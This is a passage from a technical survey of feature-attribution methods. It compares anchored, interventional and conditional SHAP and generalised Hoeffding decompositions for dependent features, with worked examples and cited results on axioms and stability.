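Relative to the baseline, feature 1 would raise the output by 0.5, but feature 2 cancels the increase, so their attributions are equal and opposite. The output is a third below the mean, and feature 2's negative attribution relative to the mean is larger in magnitude than that shortfall.

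The anchored and Hoeffding decompositions preserve different properties of the network. The anchored main effect keeps the unit's shape along one line, $x_2 = 0$, and another baseline would put the kink elsewhere. Because the Hoeffding components are orthogonal, the constant and the main effects add up to the additive function closest to $f$ in mean square. The main effects account for 80 per cent of the output variance here, and the approximation has a mean squared error of 2/45 (about 0.044), compared with 1/12 (about 0.083) for the anchored approximation $\max(0, x_1) + \max(0, x_2)$. Anchored components are therefore more useful for seeing where a unit switches on, while Hoeffding components give a better additive summary over all inputs.

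Conditional removal does not always preserve the kinks, or even straight lines. Suppose that $x_2$ equals $x_1^2$ plus independent zero-mean noise. The model $f(x) = x_2$ is linear and ignores feature 1, but the expected output given $x_1$ is $x_1^2$. Feature 1 therefore gets a curved main effect, which comes from the relationship between the features in the data.

### Averaged attributions and Christiansen's axioms

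Christiansen proved that baseline Shapley attribution from zero is the only rule that satisfies all nine of his axioms, so attributions that average over absent features must break at least one. To find out which, we fix the distribution of the features and let $f$ vary. Each feature gets its interventional SHAP value plus an equal share of the mean output, so that the contributions add up to $f$, as A1 requires. When the features are independent, the Hoeffding components give the same attributions.

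The linearity axioms, A4 and A5, hold because averages and the Shapley formula are both linear. The two axioms about ignored features, A3 and A6, also hold. If $f$ ignores feature $i$, no value $v(S)$ depends on $x_i$, and the SHAP value of $i$ is zero. *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) proves this for dependent features too. The ignored feature receives only its constant share of the mean output, which both axioms allow.

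A2, which concerns relabelling, is the first axiom to need a condition. If two features have means 0 and 1, then $x_1 + x_2$ at $(2, 2)$ gets SHAP values of 2 and 1, just as with the unequal baseline earlier. Gevaert and Saeys say that relabelling the features only relabels the results exactly when all features have the same marginal distribution. This is enough if absent features are drawn separately, but not if they are drawn together from the data. Suppose three features are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and only features 1 and 3 are correlated, with correlation $\rho$. Swapping features 1 and 2 leaves the model $(x_1 + x_2)x_3$ unchanged. But the expected output is 0 when only feature 1 is known and $\rho$ when only feature 2 is known, because in the second case the absent features 1 and 3 still vary together. At inputs with $x_1 = x_2$, the two SHAP values therefore differ by $\rho/2$.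 When absent features are drawn together, equal treatment requires exchangeable features, meaning that relabelling them leaves their whole joint distribution unchanged.

The limit axiom, A7, needs a condition on the size of the models' outputs. Let $x_1$ be uniform between 0 and 1, and let $f_n$ equal $n$ when $0 < x_1 < 1/n$ and 0 otherwise, with a second feature that the models ignore. At every input the output is eventually 0, so the models converge to the zero function. But their mean output is always 1, and the contributions tend to −1/2 and 1/2 instead of zero. This can't happen if the models share a bound or, more generally, if one function with finite averages exceeds them all. Christiansen's formula works for every Borel function, but some models have no averaged attributions. For example, $e^{x^2}$ has an infinite mean when $x$ is normally distributed with variance 1.

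Neither difficulty arises in practice if the average runs over a finite set of background rows, a version that Miroshnikov and colleagues call the empirical marginal game. Each contribution is then a finite sum of model outputs, so limits can be taken term by term without further conditions.

Miroshnikov and colleagues study another kind of limit, in which the mean squared difference between two models over the data becomes small. Conditional SHAP is more stable under this kind of limit. The squared changes in its attributions, summed over the features and averaged over the data, never exceed the mean squared difference between the models. Interventional SHAP has no such bound when features are dependent. In one of their examples, two features are noisy copies of the same quantity, which has variance 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the model $10(x_1 - x_2)$ has outputs with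 a standard deviation of about 0.14, so it hardly differs from the zero function on the data. Its interventional SHAP values, $10x_1$ and $-10x_2$, have standard deviations of about 10. Christiansen's A7 doesn't cover this failure, because it only considers models that converge at every input, including inputs that never occur in the data.

Continuity (A8) holds for averaged attributions of any network built from continuous layers such as ReLU, if the features have finite means. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) give a quantitative version in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*. If the output of $f$ changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two inputs, then so does every $v(S)$ under baseline or interventional removal. A marginal contribution is a difference of two such values, so each attribution changes by at most $2L$ times the distance.

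Under conditional removal, Lin and colleagues obtain $L + 2BM$ in place of $L$. Here $B$ is a bound on the size of the output, and $M$ limits how fast the distribution of the absent features can change with the known ones. For two normal features with variance 1 and positive correlation $\rho$, their formula gives

$$M = \tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{1 - \rho^2}},$$

which is about 0.58 for $\rho = 0.5$ and about 5 for $\rho = 0.99$. For a classifier, whose outputs are at most 1, strong correlation thus raises the permitted rate of change by 10. These are upper limits, and actual attributions may change more slowly. But for some data no finite $M$ exists, and then continuity can fail outright. Let $x_2$ be normal with mean 1 when $x_1$ is positive and mean −1 when it is negative, with both cases equally likely. The model $f(x) = x_2$ is as smooth as a model can be. Its conditional SHAP value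 for feature 1 jumps from −1/2 to 1/2 as $x_1$ passes zero.

This leaves A9, which requires the contributions to survive any change of scale that keeps zero at zero. Take $f(x) = x_1x_2$ with both features independent and uniform between −1 and 1, so each contribution is $\tfrac12x_1x_2$. Now double the negative values of feature 1 and leave the positive ones alone. The new model is $h(x_1)x_2$, where $h(x_1)$ is $2x_1$ for negative $x_1$ and $x_1$ otherwise. While $x_1$ has mean zero, the mean of $h(x_1)$ is

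$$\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot (-1) = -\tfrac14.$$

Feature 2 therefore gains a main effect of $-\tfrac14x_2$, and the interaction becomes $(h(x_1) + \tfrac14)x_2$. The new scale has no effect at the input $(0.5, 1)$, where both models output 0.5, but the contributions of features 1 and 2 change from 0.25 each to 0.375 and 0.125. Baseline Shapley attribution from zero gives each feature 0.25 in both models.

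The failure is less serious than it looks, because the counterexample rescales the feature inside the model but keeps the old distribution for its values. When a hospital replaces a blood marker by its logarithm, the numbers in its records change along with the network. If the distribution follows the change of scale, $h(x_1)$ has the distribution that $x_1$ had before, so every $v(S)$ and all the contributions stay the same, even if the change of scale moves zero. Updating the distribution does not give Integrated Gradients this invariance, as the travel-cost example showed. A2 also holds if relabelling the features relabels their distribution too, since the relabelling then has no other effect.

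A9 excludes averaging because Christiansen's rules depend only on the function $f$, not on the data. An averaging rule of this kind would have to use one fixed distribution for all models, and the only distribution unchanged by every rescaling is the point mass at zero, which is the baseline in his theorem.

### The three removal operators compared

The table applies to Shapley attributions. It also applies to the components they are computed from, except for symmetry and for rescaling of the starting value. It covers ReLU networks whose input features have finite means.

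| Property of the model | Anchored (one baseline) | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null: an ignored feature gets zero | Yes | Yes | Not in general; yes if the feature is independent of all others |
| Additivity: an additive feature has no interactions | Yes | Yes | Not in general; yes if all features are independent |
| Symmetry: interchangeable features with equal values get equal attributions | If their baseline values are equal | If the features are exchangeable | If the features are exchangeable |
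| Continuity | Yes | Yes | Only if the distribution of absent features changes gradually with the known ones |
| Piecewise linearity | Yes | With a finite set of background rows; otherwise kinks can smooth out | Not in general |
| Rescaling of a feature | If the baseline keeps its place or moves with the scale | If the distribution moves with the scale | If the distribution moves with the scale |

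## Dependent features: interventional or conditional SHAP

Interventional SHAP does better than conditional SHAP on the tests in the previous section. It assigns zero attribution to a feature that the model ignores, and it creates no interactions in an additive model. But those tests treat the model as a function of all possible inputs, many of which never occur when features depend on one another. To explain the forecast for a patient who is two metres tall, interventional SHAP combines that height with the weights of much shorter people. The network's output for such a combination may be meaningless, and conditional SHAP doesn't use it. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether failing the tests is worse than using such outputs.

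### The case for interventional SHAP

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a simple example of the ignored feature from the previous section. The model is $f(x) = x_1$, and the two binary features are always equal, taking the values 0 and 1 with probability 1/2 each. At $(1, 1)$, the output is 1/2 above its mean. Interventional SHAP attributes the whole 1/2 to feature 1, while conditional SHAP attributes 1/4 to each feature.

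They trace the second answer to a confusion between observing a value and setting it, a distinction they take from Judea Pearl's theory of causality. A falling barometer is a sign of rain, but pushing its needle down doesn't cause rain. To measure an input's effect on the output, we have to set that input and leave the others as they were. The others then keep their own joint distribution, which gives exactly the interventional value function.

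A patient's features can affect each other; for example, gaining weight may raise blood pressure. Janzing and colleagues separate these features from the numbers entered into the program, which cause the output but don't cause one another. Interventional SHAP therefore needs no causal knowledge about patients, but for the same reason it explains only the program.

Sundararajan and Najmi make a similar case with small data tables. In one, nearly all the points have $x = 1$ and $y$ equal to 1 or 2, and one rare point is at $(5, 5)$. The model is $y^2$, so its output at the rare point is 25, compared with a mean of about 2.5. Conditional SHAP assigns 11.25, half of the difference, to $x$ even though the model ignores $x$, because $x = 5$ identifies the rare point as well as $y = 5$ does.

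Another table shows that conditional SHAP can violate demand monotonicity for the model $100x + y$ with three equally likely data points.

| Input $(x, y)$ | Output | Conditional attribution to $y$ | Interventional attribution to $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | 101 | −7.9 | 0.33 |
| $(1, 0)$ | 100 | 16.1 | −0.67 |
| $(0, 1)$ | 1 | −8.2 | 0.33 |

Raising $y$ from 0 to 1 at $x = 1$ raises the output by 1 but lowers the conditional attribution to $y$ by 24. This happens because $y = 0$ occurs only when $x = 1$, so learning that $y = 0$ reveals that the output is high. A reader of these attributions would probably conclude that the model's output falls as $y$ rises.

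The problem also appears in real data. Sundararajan and Najmi used data from 442 diabetes patients to train a linear model that predicts how far the disease will progress in a year. They fitted it with Lasso, which sets many coefficients to zero, and the model used only three of the ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood serum measurement. Conditional SHAP gave nonzero attributions to the seven unused features, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero.

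### Which features take part

For a fixed set of features, conditional SHAP is linear in the model. The violation of linearity that Sundararajan and Najmi also report comes from comparing games with different sets of features. At the rare point $(5, 5)$, they explain $y^2$ with $y$ as the only feature, which gives $y$ 22.5, and $x$ with $x$ as the only feature, which gives $y$ nothing. They explain the sum $x + y^2$ with both features, and $y$ gets 13.25. If all three games include both features, $y$ gets 11.25 from $y^2$ and 2 from $x$, which add up to 13.25.

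Conditional attributions depend on which features are included, even if the model ignores the extra ones. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) derive this dependence for a duplicated feature in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. For example, let $f(x) = x_1x_2$, where the features are independent and equal to −1 or 1 with equal probability. At $(1, 1)$, each feature gets an attribution of 1/2. Now add a third feature that always equals the second. Feature 1 comes after at least one of the two copies in two thirds of the orders, and in those orders adding it raises the expected output from 0 to 1. It therefore gets 2/3, and the copies get 1/6 each. Together the copies get 1/3, less than the 1/2 that feature 2 got alone, although the model's outputs are the same. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore give different results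 because only one included a proxy for the protected attribute.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, observed the same effect in US health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the features being explained, but not to the model, conditional SHAP gave it credit and gave the others less. They suggest this could expose a model that still relies on a removed sensitive feature through its correlates, but note that simpler tools, such as correlation analysis, can also find such correlates.

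Kumar and colleagues discuss one remedy, averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. A feature that copies an earlier one then gets zero, and adding it doesn't change the other attributions. But the user must know which feature is the cause, and the attributions depend on which one they choose.

### Estimating the conditional distribution

The most direct way to compute $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ is to average the model's outputs over the training rows that share the known values. This fails with continuous features. If no other row has exactly the same age or blood pressure, then one known feature identifies the row, and $v(S) = f(x)$ for every nonempty $S$. The first feature added to $S$ gets the whole difference between $f(x)$ and the mean output. Since each feature is added first equally often, all features get the same attribution whatever the model is. Sundararajan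 and Najmi point out that a tiny amount of noise in the diabetes data would have this effect.

They tried counting rows as matches if they lay within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of the known values. This avoids the collapse, but they found no clear way to choose the width, and the attributions changed with it. Their objection applies to the estimate rather than the definition. The exact conditional expectation is well defined for continuous features, but approximating it requires modeling how the features depend on each other.

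*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) extends Kernel SHAP to dependent features. One of its methods fits a multivariate normal distribution to the features, and another weights the training rows by their similarity to the known values. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) trains a second network to predict the original network's output from any subset of the features. Both approaches rely on an additional model, whose errors can look like properties of the model being explained.

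### The case for conditional SHAP

Aas and colleagues argue that the value function should approximate $f(x)$ when we know only $x_S$. The conditional expectation is the best such approximation in mean square, so an average that ignores the information in $x_S$ about the other features is a worse one.

Frye and colleagues also argue that interventional SHAP uses many unchecked outputs of the network. Training fits the outputs only at inputs that resemble the data. At other inputs, they depend on how the network happens to extrapolate. For a handwritten digit, interventional SHAP would evaluate the network on images made by overlaying some pixels of one image on another.

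This is why, as Hiabu and colleagues also objected, two models can agree on all data and still get different interventional attributions. Kumar and colleagues describe a data set in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and normal with mean 0, and an analyst has added their product as a third feature, $x_3 = x_1x_2$. Consider the models $f(x) = x_3$ and $g(x) = x_1x_2$, which have the same output on every possible row. At $(1, 1, 1)$ the attributions are:

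| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional, $f = x_3$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Interventional, $g = x_1x_2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional, both models | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

Interventional SHAP correctly identifies which inputs each formula uses. But no data could have made training select one formula over the other, so an analyst who wants to learn about the data should not rely on the difference between their attributions.

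Frye and colleagues tested how far someone could exploit this. They trained a small network on 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further, penalising any change in output when only the entry for sex changed. The new network was just as accurate as the old one and made the same prediction for 98.5 per cent of the data. Its average interventional attribution for sex was zero, but conditional SHAP gave similar attributions for both networks.

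Frye and colleagues conclude that interventional SHAP hides the bias, since the two networks behave alike on real people. The zero is correct as a measure of the sex entry's effect on the second network's output, because the penalty removed that effect. But the network can still treat men and women differently through occupation or marital status. An auditor checking for this needs information that interventional SHAP leaves out, though comparing the average outputs for men and women would be a more direct way to get it.

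A developer can also deliberately make a model's explanations misleading. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on real data but behave differently on the artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP uses, so that the explanations make the models look fair.

Frye and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew the correct explanation in advance. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features. In 99 per cent of the points, all features were noisy readings of the same hidden binary value. In the other 1 per cent, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, which detects outliers with random trees, classified every point correctly. They counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if the first five features had the five largest attributions. Interventional SHAP failed for a quarter of the outliers at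 the lowest noise level and for two thirds at the highest, while conditional SHAP failed far less often. Interventional SHAP mixes features from points with opposite hidden values, which creates artificial outliers, so it was comparing each real outlier with many artificial ones.

The outlier experiment is better evidence than the numerical comparisons that each side offers elsewhere, because its correct answer doesn't come from either value function. For linear models, Janzing and colleagues measured errors against the interventional SHAP value itself, $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, where $\alpha_j$ is the feature's coefficient. Frye and colleagues scored value functions by their mean squared distance from the model's output, which the conditional expectation minimises by definition. On handwritten digits, their learned conditional version scored 0.0121 and the interventional one scored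 0.0448. Both comparisons show that the methods disagree considerably when features are dependent, but not which is right. Even in the outlier experiment, the correct answer describes how the data arose, so a defender of interventional SHAP could say that the forest may in fact have relied on feature 7.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the application. They recommend interventional SHAP, which they call "true to the model", for understanding a particular model, and conditional SHAP, which they call "true to the data", for learning about the world through a model. They support each recommendation with an experiment.

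For the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their average values. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster under the interventional ranking. This had to happen because the log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features. Replacing a feature with its mean lowers the log odds by exactly that feature's interventional SHAP value, so no other ranking could do better. The experiment illustrates what interventional SHAP measures in a linear model, but it doesn't test whether the method works for a network with interactions.

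The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Chen and colleagues simulated the response to a drug as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, and fitted a Lasso model. They then ranked the genes by average absolute SHAP value. Up to every position, the conditional SHAP ranking included more of the 40 genes than the interventional SHAP ranking. Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and interventional SHAP assigns zero to the dropped genes, including those used to simulate the response.

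But changing the model worked about as well. Elastic Net, a fitting method that spreads weight over correlated features, gave interventional rankings that recovered more of the true genes than Lasso's did. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. So even for a scientific question, the better remedy may be to change the model and keep interventional SHAP. Chen and colleagues tested only linear models and left open whether this holds for other models.

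Frye and colleagues show more directly what conditional SHAP measures. They used ten yes-or-no features to predict whether people had taken LSD, and trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature agreed with its conditional SHAP value in the forest trained on all ten. If a model predicts the true probabilities, its conditional value function is the probability of the outcome given the known features, so the attributions describe the data and don't depend on the model's formula.

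Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, illustrate the two purposes with one model, $f(x) = x_1$, and two dependent features. In a court, $x_1$ indicates whether a convict has previously reoffended and $x_2$ is race. The explanation should give race no credit, to show that the model doesn't use it. In a hospital, $x_1$ is a high heart rate and $x_2$ is obesity. They want obesity to get some credit for the predicted risk of a heart attack, since losing weight could lower the heart rate.

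Conditional SHAP cannot show whether losing weight would help in the hospital example. If a third factor caused both obesity and the high heart rate, the features would be just as dependent and obesity would get the same credit, but losing weight would not help. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that a causal version of SHAP would be more intuitive, but they prefer the conditional one because the causal relations are often unknown.

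They propose reporting both kinds of information by splitting each step of the conditional calculation in two. When feature $i$ arrives, they first set it to $x_i$ while the absent features keep their previous distribution, then update that distribution to reflect $x_i$. The first change is the direct part, and the second is the part that comes from dependence. For the two equal binary features at $(1, 1)$, both have a conditional SHAP value of 1/4. Feature 1's value is entirely direct and feature 2's comes entirely from dependence, so a court could see that the model doesn't use race. However, the direct parts differ from the interventional SHAP values. The direct parts add up to 1/4 here, while the interventional values add up to the full 1/2.

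### How stable the two methods are

The models in the examples so far agree exactly on the data. In practice, two models more often nearly agree, for example because a company retrained its network. In *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models*, a revised version of their 2021 paper, Miroshnikov and colleagues determine when similar models must get similar attributions.

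They treat each method as a map from models to attributions and ask in which sense of distance it is continuous. Let $P$ be the distribution of the data. The second distribution they need is

$$\tilde P = \frac{1}{2^d}\sum_{S \subseteq N} P_{X_S} \otimes P_{X_{\bar S}}.$$

An input drawn from $\tilde P$ combines the values of a randomly chosen set of features from one data row with the remaining values from another, independent row. Interventional SHAP uses mixed inputs of this kind. If the features are independent, $\tilde P$ equals $P$.

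The bound in the previous section makes conditional SHAP continuous with respect to $P$, while interventional SHAP is continuous with respect to $\tilde P$. If two models $f$ and $g$ have a root mean squared difference of $\lVert f - g\rVert_{\tilde P}$ over mixed inputs, the root mean squared change in any one attribution over the data is at most $C_d\,\lVert f - g\rVert_{\tilde P}$. By the general formula, $C_d$ is 2 for two features and about 7 for ten. Interventional SHAP is therefore stable too, as long as the models also agree on mixed inputs.

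Whether agreement on the data alone is enough depends on how the mixed inputs relate to the data, and there are three cases:

- Mixed inputs can fall where data never do. Two models with identical outputs on the data can then get different interventional attributions, as with $x_3$ and $x_1x_2$ above.
- Mixed inputs fall only where data can, and for every choice of $S$ no region is more than a fixed number of times as likely under mixing as in the data. Interventional SHAP is then stable, but the guarantee weakens as that number grows. If it is 3, an attribution can change by at most 5 times as much as the model, both measured as root mean squares over the data.
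- Mixed inputs fall only where data can, but some regions are rarer in the data by an unlimited factor. Miroshnikov and colleagues give a condition on pairs of features under which no bound exists at all.

The third case includes any two jointly normal features with a nonzero correlation, however small. Suppose the correlation is positive and feature 1 is extremely low. Feature 2 is then usually low as well, and the lower feature 1 is, the rarer an ordinary value of feature 2 becomes. After mixing, ordinary values of feature 2 are as common alongside an extremely low feature 1 as they are overall. Changing a model's output for such pairs can have almost no effect on its average error but a much larger effect on its attributions.

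These are worst cases, and a trained network may extrapolate more sensibly. But even linear models can have this problem, as $10(x_1 - x_2)$ did in the previous section. Miroshnikov and colleagues also consider $(1 + \alpha)x_1 + (1 - \alpha)x_2 + x_3$, where all features have mean zero and the first two are nearly identical. Every choice of $\alpha$ gives almost the same predictions. The interventional attributions to the first two features are $(1 + \alpha)x_1$ and $(1 - \alpha)x_2$, so retraining could move all of their combined credit from one to the other. The conditional attributions stay close to $x_1$ and $x_2$.

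Their remedy is to group dependent features and treat each group as one player. If the groups are independent, each group's attribution is the same under interventional and conditional SHAP, and it is stable in both senses. Grouping also fixes the earlier example with a duplicated feature, since feature 1 and the pair of copies each get 1/2 again. However, the explanation no longer distinguishes between features in the same group, and in many data sets no grouping makes the groups fully independent.

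### Choosing the baseline or background

Interventional removal still requires a choice of reference values to replace the absent features. Kumar and colleagues suggest reading attributions as answers to a contrastive question of the form "why this output rather than that one?" On this reading, each choice of reference corresponds to a different question.

| Values for absent features | Question that the attributions answer |
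|---|---|
| One baseline $b$ | Why is the output $f(x)$ rather than $f(b)$? |
| Data rows from the whole population | Why does the output differ from the population's average output? |
| Data rows from a selected group | Why does the output differ from that group's average output? |
| Values drawn conditionally on the known features | How does learning each value change the best estimate of the output? |

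A single baseline suits a user who has a specific comparison in mind. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They suggest a baseline that keeps the applicant's own values for features the applicant can't change, such as age, so that these features get zero attribution. But the user has to choose the baseline and keep it in mind when reading the result, and sometimes no baseline is clearly better than another.

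Averaging over the population avoids that choice, but the average output may be a strange comparison point. Kumar and colleagues point out that there may be no possible input that produces it, so nobody would have expected it. The average also depends on the model. Suppose that $x$ is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, independently of $y$, and compare the models $\sqrt{x} + y$ and $x + y$. The second responds more strongly to $x$ everywhere in this range. But at $x = 2$, Sundararajan and Najmi calculate an attribution to $x$ of about 0.03 under the first model and 0 under the second, because 2 is exactly the average of $x$. The smaller attribution under the second model is correct if attributions should explain a departure from the mean, but odd if they should measure influence. Janzing and colleagues defend unequal attributions to interchangeable features for the same reason: a value further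 from its mean contributes more to the departure.

Drawing absent features separately instead of together can change even the mean output. Suppose $f(x) = x_1x_2$, both features are 0 in half of the data and both are 1 in the other half, and we explain the output at $(1, 1)$. With joint draws, the mean output is 0.5 and each feature gets an attribution of 0.25. With separate draws, the mean output is 0.25 and each feature gets 0.375. Sundararajan and Najmi use this example to show that forcing the features to be independent differs from averaging over the data, though people call both methods interventional.

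They also prove that baseline Shapley is a limiting case of conditional SHAP for an artificial distribution. In this distribution, the features are independent, and each almost always equals its baseline value and very rarely its value in $x$. Conditioning on some features then leaves the others at the baseline. In this sense the methods in the table differ only in the distribution they assume, and a user who knows which comparison they want can choose it directly. Many users apparently don't know which comparison they want. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and others in which many data scientists did not accurately understand what SHAP values represent but still used them to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

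## The Hoeffding decomposition extended to dependent inputs

When features depend on one another, interventional SHAP uses model outputs at inputs that may never occur, and conditional SHAP can credit features that the model ignores. For many distributions, the generalised Hoeffding decomposition depends only on the model's outputs where data can occur, and it has no components for features that the model ignores. But its components are harder to compute, and dependence between features can produce main effects that don't appear in the model's formula.

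### Why conditional expectations no longer isolate interactions

For two features, Hoeffding's formula gives the interaction as $\mathbb{E}[f \mid x_1, x_2] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_1] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_2] + \mathbb{E}[f]$. A pure interaction should average to zero when only $x_1$ is known. Averaging the formula over feature 2, given $x_1$, cancels the first two terms and leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_2] \;\big|\; X_1 = x_1\bigr].$$

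If the features are independent, conditioning on $X_1 = x_1$ does not change the distribution of $X_2$, so the second term equals the mean output and the difference is zero. If they are dependent, the difference usually varies with $x_1$, so the supposed interaction still contains an effect of feature 1 alone.

In the earlier example $x_1 + x_2$, with standard normal features of correlation $\rho$, the interaction was $-\rho(x_1 + x_2)$. Its mean given $x_1$ is $-\rho(1+\rho)x_1$. Because the components are correlated, their variances do not add up to the output variance. For $\rho = 0.8$, the output variance is 3.6, but the component variances are 3.24, 3.24 and 2.30, a total of about 8.8.

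Sobol' indices have the same problem. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, estimated the classical indices of $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ for two positively correlated features. They got 0.64 and 0.65 for the main effects and 0.41 for the interaction, which sum to 1.7 even though the indices are supposed to be shares of the variance.

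### Hierarchical orthogonality

Charles Stone proposed a weaker requirement in 1994. A component need not be orthogonal to all the others, but it must be orthogonal to every function of fewer of its own features:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f_S(X_S)\, h(X_T)\bigr] = 0 \quad \text{for every } T \subsetneq S \text{ and every function } h \text{ with finite variance}.$$

This is hierarchical orthogonality. In 2007 Giles Hooker recast the decomposition as a constrained least-squares problem, which Ferrere and colleagues write as

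$$\min_{\{g_S\}}\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\Bigl(f(X) - \sum_{S \subseteq N} g_S(X_S)\Bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where the functions $g_S$ must be hierarchically orthogonal. The minimum is zero. After the best approximation of $f$ by functions of fewer features, the remainder is orthogonal to all such functions, so the component for the full set of features can absorb it. The components therefore add up to $f$ exactly, and the constraint alone decides how to split it.

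Chastaing and colleagues use an equivalent form of the constraint, $\mathbb{E}[f_S(X_S) \mid X_{S \setminus \{i\}}] = 0$ for every feature $i$ in $S$. This is the centring condition from the independent case, except that the average over feature $i$ uses its distribution given the other features in $S$.

The decomposition has to allow correlation between two components when neither one's feature set contains the other's. In $x_1 + x_2$, the natural components are $x_1$ and $x_2$. Making $x_2$ orthogonal to $x_1$ would mean replacing it with $x_2 - \rho x_1$, which is not a function of feature 2 alone. Similarly, the interaction of features 1 and 2 may be correlated with a function of feature 3. If we ruled that out, the decomposition of a model that ignores feature 3 could require a main effect for that feature.

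For two features, the constraint gives a pair of equations for the main effects. One is

$$f_1(x_1) = \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_1] - \mathbb{E}[f] - \mathbb{E}[f_2(X_2) \mid x_1],$$

and the other exchanges the two features. Each main effect is the conditional main effect minus whatever the other feature's main effect already explains. Chastaing and colleagues solve the equations by alternation: start with $f_2 = 0$, compute $f_1$, use it to compute $f_2$, and repeat.

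They also define a new sensitivity index for each component, which is its variance plus its covariances with the components that neither contain it nor lie within it, all divided by the output variance. These indices always add to 1, but they can be negative. For $x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2$ with correlation 0.8, the index of feature 1 is 4/3 and that of feature 2 is −1/3, because feature 2 mostly cancels variation that feature 1 causes. *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* (2013) cautions that the conclusions of an analysis can depend on how one splits an index into a feature's own part and the part due to dependence.

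The components give Shapley attributions as before, where $v(S)$ is the sum of all components whose features lie in $S$. With dependent features, this $v(S)$ differs from the conditional expectation because it drops every component that involves a feature outside $S$, whereas the conditional expectation replaces those components with their averages given $x_S$.

### When the decomposition exists and is unique

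Chastaing and colleagues prove that every model whose output has finite variance has exactly one such decomposition, under a condition on the joint density $p$ of the features. There must be a number $M > 0$ such that, for every set $S$ and at every input,

$$p(x) \ge M\, p_S(x_S)\, p_{\bar S}(x_{\bar S}),$$

where $p_S$ is the density of the features in $S$. The product on the right, without $M$, is the density of the mixed inputs from the previous section. The condition is therefore the one under which Miroshnikov and colleagues found interventional SHAP to be stable, with $1/M$ as the limit on how much likelier a region can be under mixing than in the data.

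A density that stays between two positive bounds on a box satisfies this condition. Two features also satisfy it, with $M = \alpha$, if they are independent in a fraction $\alpha$ of the rows and each feature has the same distribution in those rows as in the rest. The features can depend on each other in any way in the remaining rows. Two correlated normal features don't satisfy the condition, as the previous section explained.

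*Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) proves existence and uniqueness under two different assumptions, which do cover that case. One is that two sets of features share no information beyond the features they have in common. This excludes duplicated columns and features computed from others. It also excludes two features that always have the same sign, even if neither determines the other, because the effect of a model that depends only on the sign could then be attributed to either feature.

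The other assumption limits how strongly sets of features can depend on one another. For each pair of sets, Il Idrissi and colleagues take the largest correlation between a function of one set and a function of the other, after removing whatever depends only on the shared features. They put the negatives of these correlations in a matrix with ones on the diagonal, which must be positive definite. For two normal features with correlation $\rho$, the largest correlation is $|\rho|$, so any $\rho$ strictly between −1 and 1 is allowed.

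With more features, the assumption can fail even when the features are far from determining one another. For three normal features with equal pairwise correlations, the matrix is not positive definite if the correlation is 0.5 or more. The assumption is sufficient but not necessary, since some models of such features still have an explicit decomposition.

Uniqueness also presupposes hierarchical orthogonality. Il Idrissi and colleagues point out that other constraints would give other decompositions.

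### Additive models and ignored features

Uniqueness makes two of the properties from the earlier comparison easy to prove. If $f(x) = g(x_1) + h(x_2)$, then the functions $g(x_1) - \mathbb{E}[g(X_1)]$ and $h(x_2) - \mathbb{E}[h(X_2)]$, together with a constant, add up to $f$. Both functions average to zero, which is the only constraint on a main effect, so by uniqueness they are the main effects and there is no interaction. The same argument works for any sum of functions of fewer features, because we can decompose each term using only its own features and add the results.

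An ignored feature gets nothing for the same reason: the decomposition of $f$ as a function of the other features already satisfies the constraint. As long as the decomposition is unique, it is therefore minimal in Gevaert and Saeys's terms, however strongly the features depend on one another. Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, proves both properties for a version adapted to decision trees and shows that a tree's unused features are the same in this version as under interventional SHAP.

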